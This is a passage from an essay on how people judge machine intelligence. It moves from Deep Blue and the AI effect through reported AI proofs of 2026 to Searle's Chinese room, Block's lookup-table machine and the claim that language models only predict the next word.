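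His revised criterion was not very precise. In 1951 he had written that chimpanzees were the only apes reliably reported to make tools, and then only in captivity. After Goodall's work he considered abandoning the criterion, but replied that evolution leaves no hard-and-fast lines. Because tools are paramount in human life and rare among apes, he classed chimpanzees as "incipient tool-makers". This may be a fair description, but it is no longer a test, because he does not specify how often or how skilfully an animal must make tools to count as a tool-maker. CARTA's *Tool Manufacture and Use*, a reference page on human origins, offers a more definite criterion, which is that humans use one tool to make another, whereas chimpanzees combine several tools only up to a limit. A field worker could test this by looking for wild chimpanzees that shape one tool with another, and finding them would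 refute it.

Goodall's observation changed a judgment about chimpanzee minds, whatever its effect on the definition of "man". The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched captive chimpanzees make tools and found no clear sign that an ape could shape an object for a use it only imagined. He inferred that apes make tools only when they can see the reward. But Goodall's chimpanzees collected and trimmed stems before any termite nest was in sight. Oakley accepted this as evidence against Köhler and wrote that the chimpanzee's sense of past and future was less limited than Köhler had thought, though still very limited compared with ours.

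### What people wrote about chess beforehand

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They had some reason to expect that such a machine would play somewhat as people do. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes their program as the first meant to imitate the playing styles of human grandmasters. It also gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that playing perfectly by listing every possible game would require examining about 10¹²⁰ games. No computer could do that, so a strong program would apparently have to pick out the few moves worth considering, as a master does.

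Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was more definite in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Some programs might do so, but they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. One might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

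Hofstadter labelled this prediction a speculation, but it is worth recording because a single event could refute it. He would be wrong if a program that could only play chess beat the world champion. Davis remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. To choose a move, it worked through its legal moves, the possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored each final position with a formula that weighed factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then worked backwards from these scores, choosing the best move for itself at each of its turns and assuming that Kasparov would choose the move worst for Deep Blue at each of his.

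The Washington Examiner puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second, with an average of three minutes for a move, or about 36 billion positions per move. A typical chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so looking at every line six moves deep (three by each player) means examining about 1.8 billion positions, and seven deep means about 64 billion. Deep Blue therefore could not have examined every line seven moves deep in an average turn. Programs search deeper by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. For example, once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to that move.

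The article concludes that computers do not reason or think but "simply calculate". Kasparov had formed a different impression in an earlier match. In Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE*, he dates his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to 10 February 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the opening game. He could see no forced way for the machine to win it back, but his instincts told him that it probably would. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". A machine that looks far enough ahead can play such a move by working out the consequences, so the move alone doesn't show whether instinct or calculation produced it. Deep Blue's engineers could explain the process, whereas Pfungst had to discover Hans's by experiment.

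### How people redescribed the win

In 1996, Drew McDermott, a professor of computer science at Yale, told his introductory class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best chess players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admits that he was wrong and observes that many people were rushing to assure everyone that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, in a match Kasparov went on to win. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told reporters, according to The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that you can bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

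I think Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is easier to defend than the charge of moving the goalposts suggests. He had believed that winning at chess required general intelligence, but then Deep Blue, a machine with no other abilities, started winning. Either Deep Blue was generally intelligent or chess did not require general intelligence. There was plenty of evidence against the first option that had nothing to do with chess, such as Deep Blue's inability to discuss poetry or be bored, so Hofstadter gave up his earlier belief.

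His comparison with flight is weaker. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and by the same reasoning Deep Blue might think about chess in a way that people don't. Nobody disputes what the machine did, so whether to call its search "thinking" is close to Dijkstra's question of whether submarines can swim.

Seventeen years later Hofstadter had a different complaint. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, and asks whether it reveals anything about how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. He is asking for a theory of human thought. One could test a program for that too, by checking whether it makes the same moves and mistakes as people. Deep Blue would do badly, but that would not be a reason to call it unintelligent, since an octopus can be intelligent even though it tells us little about ourselves.

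Others named a new ability as the test. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's view that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test is the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction. The point about chess does not help him much, because once a computer writes a story, a mathematician can reduce that to operations on symbols too. Writing fiction is at least something to try, but the article gives no pass mark, and a language model can now write a short story in a few seconds.

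### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an odd paradox in which each success of AI research stops being counted as part of the field, leaving researchers with only the unsolved problems. The best-known version is in Hofstadter's 1979 book, where he credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If that were the definition of intelligence, "machines are not intelligent" would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

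People often illustrate the effect with an imaginary witness. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with a friend of the writer suggesting that most people in 1995 would have found today's systems humanlike, perhaps superhuman. The guess is plausible and close to what Oriol Vinyals said about himself seven years ago. But people in 1995 might have changed their minds after using the systems for a few weeks.

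Some better evidence comes from five studies that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran at Stanford, with 5,111 participants in all. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they drew up a list of 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive of humans, such as humour, morality, beliefs, love and having a personality. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

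In the second study, Santoro and Monin divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. The third study tested whether the cause was merely thinking of something non-human in human terms, and the fourth tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. In the fifth, just mentioning advances in AI produced the shift.

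Neither Simmons nor the psychologists' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports the size of the effect. Two groups of 400 are usually enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call small. So the result shows that opinions changed, but the change may have been small.

Santoro and Monin also call their finding the AI effect, but they asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. They expected people to downgrade logic, language and the other attributes humans share with machines, but people did not. Someone who stops counting chess as intelligence because a computer plays it is downgrading a shared attribute in this way. The experiments therefore support the idea that people emphasise what machines lack, but not the idea that they downgrade what machines have. They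 also took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and people may no longer see humour as distinctively human now that chatbots make jokes.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to perform.

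Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He agreed that Babbage's design gave her no reason to expect more, but denied that this settled what other machines could do. She might have meant that a machine never does anything really new. Turing wondered who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. She might instead have meant that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not bothered to calculate what they would do.

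Turing expected critics to attribute his surprise at a machine's output to a creative act in his own mind. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in working out consequences, which is largely what mathematics consists of.

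Later in the paper, Turing proposed building machines that learn, and noted that the teacher of such a machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Engineers today know how to order a computer to train a language model, but that doesn't mean they know how to order it to prove a particular theorem that nobody has proved. So if Lovelace's claim is that a machine can't produce a result that no person knew how to produce, one new proof of a hard theorem would refute it, but if her claim is that whatever a machine produces really belongs to the people who built it, no proof could refute it.

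### Two proofs from 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* explains that the problem is whether the equations can "blow up", for example with a whirlpool that keeps intensifying until the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The proof shows that they can. Plus' *Has AI cracked 1m maths problem* says this does not endanger aircraft, because the result does not affect the settings in which engineers use the equations.

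OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary manuscript and in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that a human-led effort was close behind. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

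The other proof concerns percolation, a simple model of how water seeps through porous rock. In an infinite grid in *d* dimensions, each link between neighbouring points is open with probability *p*, independently of the others. θ(*p*) is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster of points connected by open links. It is zero when *p* is small, because all the clusters are finite, and positive when *p* is above some critical value *p*c. The conjecture was that θ(*p*c) = 0 in every dimension from two upwards, meaning that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the threshold.

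Warwick Powell, an essayist who is unimpressed by the result as a sign of intelligence, recounts its history. Mathematicians had settled the conjecture in two dimensions by 1980. In 1990 Takashi Hara and Gordon Slade settled it in all dimensions from 19 upwards, and later work lowered that to 11. Three to ten dimensions remained open. In 2024 Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan showed that the conjecture would follow from an inequality about finite networks. According to Powell, a model from Anthropic then proved the inequality within days, under light human direction.

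The model proposed intermediate statements and tried to prove them in Lean, discarding those that failed and building on the rest. It started from known correlation inequalities, which concern how much more likely one event makes another. From these it built, step by step, a hierarchy of covariances (measures of how far two quantities vary together), each conditional on certain things holding in the network. The finished proof runs to about 87,000 lines. Specialists had failed for decades to prove this statement and the Navier–Stokes one, so both proofs refute the version of Lovelace's claim that a proof could refute.

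### An answer that nobody understands yet

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede accept that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof makes the result certain, but deny that OpenAI has clearly solved the problem. They argue that a real solution needs both a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, and an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians see why the statement is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first grasping some ideas that others could share, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

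The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding from a proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, gives understanding as one reason why a proof of Navier–Stokes matters. De Toffoli and Duede therefore did not invent this demand to exclude machines, and they also apply it to people. They cite a complaint from 1993 that a famous insight of Thurston's had become a roadblock for others because its published proofs were incomplete. They would change their verdict if given a proof that is both formally correct and intelligible, which they expect future AI systems to produce. One could make this test more exact by asking whether, within five years, specialists have explained the argument in a graduate course or used its ideas to prove something else.

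Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, described the danger in a post of 3 September, five days before the announcement, using this problem as his example (Tao 2026, *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*). A company might run the whole search privately with enormous computing power and technically solve the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

De Toffoli and Duede also argue that mathematicians do much besides solving problems, and that there is no "mathematical checkmate", so AI cannot defeat them as Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. That may well be right, but these arguments are about what mathematics is for, not whether the model is intelligent. Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, filled notebooks with formulas and mostly left out the proofs. Other mathematicians spent decades supplying them and didn't think him less intelligent for omitting them.

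### Refined brute force

Powell argues that the percolation proof was "refined brute force", not intelligence. On his account, the model's training made some steps seem more likely than others, which narrowed an infinite search to a manageable one, and Lean rejected whatever was wrong. He compares this to codebreaking, where nobody calls a search through possible keys insight, however cleverly one prunes it. Intelligence, for Powell, involves forming new concepts from sparse data, under tight limits on attention and energy. His examples are recognising a fruitful reformulation, suddenly seeing a simple principle, and dropping an approach because it feels sterile. He says none of this happened.

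Part of Powell's argument could be tested. If a model introduced a new mathematical object that specialists then adopted, he would have to grant it one of the things he says was missing. But the phrase "refined brute force" fits too many cases. A human mathematician also tries steps that experience suggests, checks them and abandons most of them. Powell describes the hierarchy of covariances as one path through a narrowed space of possibilities, but one could describe any proof that way once it has been found. For this description to count against the model and not against human mathematicians, he would need to point to a human proof that is not such a path and explain how to tell.

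Under the energy requirement, a more efficient chip could make the same proof count as intelligent. Powell estimates that a year of concentrated human thought uses about 40 kilowatt-hours and that mathematicians spent between 50 and 200 person-years on percolation, which comes to between 2,000 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours. He guesses that the machine's run took "tens to hundreds of kilowatt-hours or more", and concludes that the human route was far more efficient, but by his own figures it was probably less efficient. The comparison is very rough, because the human years also produced the reduction that the model started from, and his figure for the machine leaves out the energy used to train it.

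### Tao's "general cleverness"

Tao had suggested a gentler distinction in December 2025. He doubted that the tools of the time could achieve genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may involve chance or brute computation, may be fallible, and may be either uninterpretable or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. He compared the disappointment of learning how such a tool solved a problem to that of learning how a magician did a trick.

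Tao offers this mainly as practical advice to treat the tools as a source of sometimes clever ideas and to check them strictly. The advice has held up well. Nicholson (2026), in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, reports that in 2024 Tao likened an earlier OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and that by March 2026 he thought current models "ready for primetime". Those are judgements of usefulness, so he could revise them without changing the distinction.

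The distinction is harder to use as a criterion for intelligence. A model's method of finding a proof fits cleverness if nobody can follow it, because it is then uninterpretable, and also if people can follow it and find familiar techniques, because it is then traceable. That leaves methods that people can follow but that resemble nothing in the training data. It would be fair to look for these, although Tao does not promise to call them intelligence, and very few human proofs would qualify. His comparison with magic also describes how the AI effect feels to someone experiencing it. Learning how a trick works should change what one believes about a magician, who was pretending to do something else, but learning that a model proved a theorem by search does not change the fact that it proved the theorem.

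### When a change of criterion is justified

People often discover what is wrong with a criterion only when something unexpected meets it. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 compares AI to a contrast dye, which reveals what was already there unnoticed. Thinking about AI companions made a student who had friends online notice a long-held assumption that such friends would meet if one of them happened to be nearby. A late revision is therefore not proof of bad faith, since Hofstadter, for example, could hardly have learned from Deep Blue before it existed.

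The essay borrows a better test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also revised their theory, adding circles to the planets' orbits, but these explained only what people had already seen. The essay gives the ARC puzzles, a series of reasoning tests, as an example of the better kind of revision in AI. When models caught up with people on one version, its makers published a harder one that tests further abilities, and anyone could check whether models passed it too.

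By this standard, a change in the criterion for intelligence is justified if it meets two conditions. The old criterion must have a fault that would matter whether a person, an animal or a machine had met it, and the new criterion must specify in advance a result that would reverse the verdict. A change that fails either condition only protects the existing verdict.

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess satisfies the first part, since a person who could play superb chess and do nothing else would have exposed the same fault in the test. He must also stop treating Kasparov's victories as evidence of deep thought, which is compatible with his remark that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. But "chess doesn't require thought" doesn't supply a new test. Someone who gave up chess as the criterion, then fiction, then mathematics, with a sound reason each time but never a new test, would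 have learned a good deal about those activities without making any claim about machines that could be proved wrong.

The rule also applies to people who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. If they count every revision as an instance of the AI effect, they leave sceptics no way to correct a mistake, and no evidence could count against either their accusation or the position they are attacking.

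Mathematicians have little time to write down the next criterion. Matt Baker explains in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that he twice put off writing about AI because a larger result arrived first. Someone who shares Powell's view could still write the criterion down this week. They would have to say what makes a concept new, choose a few specialists to judge, and have them apply the same standard to a batch of recent human proofs. If most of the human proofs failed, the criterion would be too strict to separate people from machines.

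## The Chinese room and the giant lookup table

Whenever a machine has met a criterion for conversation, chess or mathematics, some people have objected that it produced the result in the wrong way. Two thought experiments from around 1980 give the best reasons for taking that objection seriously. Each describes a system that gives all the right replies but works in a way that makes people reluctant to credit it with a mind.

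### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle used the term "strong AI" for their view that a computer running the right program has a mind.

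Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match Chinese symbols with the ones he should hand out in response, recognising them only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

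His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program, because he performs the same operations on the symbols as a computer would.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later restated this more generally. Programs consist of rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax), minds have thoughts with meanings (semantics), and syntax alone is not enough for semantics. He uses the room to support that last claim.

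People sometimes take the room's rules to be a lookup table, which is a stored list of inputs with a reply to each. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for instance, describes the room this way. But Searle allows himself "any formal program you like", and this affects which objections work against him. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers. A finite book can't list every answer, so it must contain rules for working them out. Choi says that a system memorises a subject if its description has to grow with the number of answers it gives, and knows the subject if a fixed description can produce unlimited answers. By this definition the rulebook knows arithmetic. Searle could accept this and still reply that he can follow the book's multiplication rules without understanding a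 word of Chinese.

### The systems reply

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, holds that the whole system understands the stories even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

Searle answers by letting the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

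That last step does not follow. A part of a person can do things that the person can't; your immune system, for example, can recognise a virus you have never heard of. Searle considers the possibility that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But his opponents deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only this. He accuses them, with some justice, of begging the question when they infer understanding from correct answers, but he also begs it when he describes the Chinese subsystem this way.

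Asking the man whether he understands Chinese does not settle the question, because his answer depends on the language used. Searle counts only the man's answer in English, which is no, but if asked in Chinese, the man will follow the rules and write that he does, as a native speaker would.

Searle wants a machine to know what words mean, as he does when he reads English but not when he looks at Chinese. No conversation could reveal whether a machine has this knowledge, because he stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The reader knows that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese only because Searle imagines being the man and reports on it, and nobody can make that report on behalf of a computer.

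Searle's critics at Yale objected, much as Turing had, that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too. Searle replied that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. This is a fair distinction, since a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. But it leaves an outsider with no way to find out whether a given machine understands anything.

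### Block's stored conversations

The machine in philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is much simpler than Searle's room. Block attacks a definition of intelligence inspired by Turing's game: the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

A very large team of programmers writes out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To give that party a definite personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, prints the fourth sentence of one of them,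 and continues this way for the rest of the hour.

This machine is intelligent under the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to Jones, who appears to be a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other.

Rapaport takes the opposite view of Turing's game, saying that how a system passes is irrelevant to the verdict because the judge responds only to its output. This accurately describes the judge's position, but a judge who learned how Jones plays should change the verdict on Jones, even though the moves are the same.

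Block calls his view psychologism, meaning that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many courses on the philosophy of AI start from this position. Psychologism allows a machine to be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He considers the lookup-table machine unintelligent because all it does is search a list, not because people made it, and it would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident. A machine that could learn and solve problems would be intelligent in its own right, whoever had built it.

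### The size of the table

Suppose the judge may type 1,000 characters, each chosen from 30 symbols (the alphabet, a space and a few punctuation marks). There are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could hold a complete reply, the table would need the atoms of about 10¹³⁹⁷ universes.

Most of those inputs are gibberish, but the table would still be too large to build without them. English is predictable, so each further character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. There are therefore still about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of 1,000 characters. Block considered an hour-long test of 100 sentences and guessed that each could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so the table only has to cover the possible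 combinations of the judge's 50 sentences, but there are 10⁷⁵⁰ of those. Even four such sentences from the judge, about as many as in a typical game in Jones and Bergen's experiment, allow 10⁶⁰ combinations, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this into a time limit. People speaking at 200 words a minute produce about 17 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber calculated that a memory the size of the universe, even with information packed far more densely than is realistic, would run out after 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times as old, the memory would last little more than half a second longer. A memory with a radius of one mile and a plausible density would last less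 than six seconds.

### What the size does and doesn't prove

Block expected people to object that his machine is impossible. He replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a genuine banknote were defined as one that passes every check a bank can make, a perfect forgery would refute the definition, even if no forger could ever print one. Block's machine refutes the definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation in the same way.

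The table's size matters for judging real machines, though. If no lookup table could keep up a conversation for even a minute, a machine that talks sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something other than looking up replies. Shieber (2007) uses this argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* to defend conversation as a test. He agrees with Block in principle but adds to the definition a condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Any real machine that passes a long enough test must meet this condition, so the judge learns something about how the machine works from the conversation alone.

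A real machine could still store replies to only the most likely questions. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber responds to this possibility by sampling questions at random. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible questions, its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 sampled questions is at most about 1 in 500. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance is at most about 1 in 10²⁷.

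This calculation assumes that the questions are random, but people's questions are not. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, much of which programmers could anticipate. A judge who wants to rule out a table should ask something that nobody could have stored, such as the product of two random 20-digit numbers, since there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs. *Representation in large language models* observes that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 can't give you 13 × 12.

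Showing that a system is not a lookup table does not show that it is intelligent, since a pocket calculator can multiply without one. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection and allows that some other objection might succeed.

### Maudlin on how a machine was made

Tim Maudlin relied on the lookup table in February 2026, when he criticised the Nature comment on human-level AI in Daily Nous. He rightly considers the table's size irrelevant, because the example is conceptual. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. We can call Block's machine unintelligent because Block told us everything it does. A language model does not work by searching a list of complete conversations, so calling it unintelligent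 requires a separate argument.

Maudlin's other argument, which he illustrated with artificial fruit, is that knowing how a machine was made is evidence, not bias. When we attribute intelligence to someone, we infer the best explanation of their behaviour, so we should use all the information we have. A brilliant answer from a person tells us less if that person could have looked it up on a phone. Maudlin would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

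He is right that a machine's history is evidence, but it has to be weighed against the other evidence. Gilestro does this with Bayesian reasoning, treating behaviour and mechanism as jointly relevant. This means multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by how much likelier the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that somebody who knows how a machine was built puts the odds that it is intelligent at 1 to 100. Friendly conversation should not change those odds if an unintelligent imitator, trained on human conversations, would chat just as well. But suppose the machine then solves ten unrelated problems of kinds that its makers never prepared it for, and each success is twice as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. The odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but evidence of this kind can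 outweigh a reasonable doubt based on a machine's origins.

Maudlin infers from the lookup table that no output could be enough by itself to show intelligence. The table does show that output can't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't rule out output as strong evidence. Someone looking for the best explanation of what a real machine does can ignore the table, since no such table could exist. To discount the machine's results, Maudlin needs an unintelligent mechanism that would produce the same results and fit in a data centre. Researchers can look for such a mechanism inside the model.

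### Checking the mechanism

Block's condition is a process criterion that an engineer could check by opening the machine and looking for a separate stored entry for each possible conversation. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of entries in such a table. If the engineer instead found a program of fixed size working out each reply, the machine would not be the kind Block describes. The same check applies to people. Whether human minds work like his machine is an empirical question, and Block says the evidence from cognitive psychology is overwhelmingly against the idea.

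Block's criterion is clear only for the extreme case of the lookup table. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, but says he wishes he could explain more exactly what that is. He also suggested that a robot might not be thinking if it worked out your replies from a description of your psychological mechanisms. Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far. Most machines that anyone might actually build fall between a stored list and a simulated mind, and Block gives no rule for them.

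An engineer cannot check Searle's condition as he states it. He says he would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, but would stop once he learned that it was running a formal program. An engineer could find the program, but Searle also says that people run any number of programs and still think, so finding one does not show that understanding is absent. He thinks understanding depends on whether the system has the same causal powers as a brain, and he does not say how to recognise those powers. He calls it an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff could have them, but his argument does not specify what to measure in a Martian who spoke fluent Chinese, or what result would show that the Martian did not understand it.

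## The objection that a language model only predicts the next word

People who grant that a language model gives good answers but deny that it is intelligent often say that it only predicts the next word. This is another process criterion. People dispute the word "only", but the factual part is much easier to check than Searle's requirement about causal powers, because engineers know how they train these models.

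### How a model learns to predict

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable after the same text.

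The penalty at each point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 90% gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 1% gets about 4.6. Pretraining only lowers the average penalty, so "next-word prediction" is an accurate name for its objective.

A program writes by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again. The company that runs a chatbot decides how the program picks tokens. Always picking the most likely token makes the prose predictable, while picking at random makes it more varied.

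Before releasing a chatbot, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also have people compare its answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. The model still produces probabilities for the next token, but "predicts" is a slightly odd word for this, because the probabilities are no longer estimates of the next word in an existing text.

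Developers can also connect the model to tools. A program treats some of the model's output as commands, such as to search the web, carries them out and adds the results to the text. The model then continues the text.

### What the description leaves out

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as the first misconception. Lin accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism, but argues that treating it as a full account of what a finished system can do confuses the objective of pretraining with the behaviour of what developers later build on top of it.

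Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects the language model Codex to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Adding the databases improved the results, although Codex still worked by predicting tokens. A sceptic could fairly reply that the databases supplied the knowledge, so the gain doesn't show much about the model's intelligence, but the model did have to work out which queries to send.

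Lin draws three further distinctions: between the range of answers a model has learned and the single answer it gives, between what is in the weights and what is in the current conversation or an outside database, and between being good at a task and being an agent with beliefs and aims. People who say that a model merely repeats its training data overlook the second distinction, because they treat the weights as a store of documents. Gilestro points out that the weights are too small to hold all those documents. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. This rules out only wholesale copying, since a model can still memorise particular passages, and an ordinary compression program also shrinks text without understanding it.

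Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, collects several versions of the "only" objection, which critics have nicknamed "justaism". He answers with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of analysis for an information-processing system: what the system is for, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry the procedure out. A person senses cold by comparing the firing rates of two kinds of nerve cell in the skin, but that doesn't show that the person isn't sensing cold. Likewise, a complete description of a model's arithmetic cannot by itself show that no psychological description applies. If it could, a complete description of nerve cells would show that people don't think.

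Shevlin admits that some psychological words apply only when a particular mechanism is involved. People with aphantasia report no mental pictures, yet many can still tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say that they solve the problem without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Someone could hold that "intelligence" works like "mental imagery" and excludes anything done by predicting tokens, but they would have to say which mechanism intelligence requires and why.

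A language model's training objective doesn't show how the model predicts the next word. Von Osten rewarded his horse Hans for tapping out correct answers, and he would have done the same if Hans had been adding instead of responding to people's unintentional cues.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

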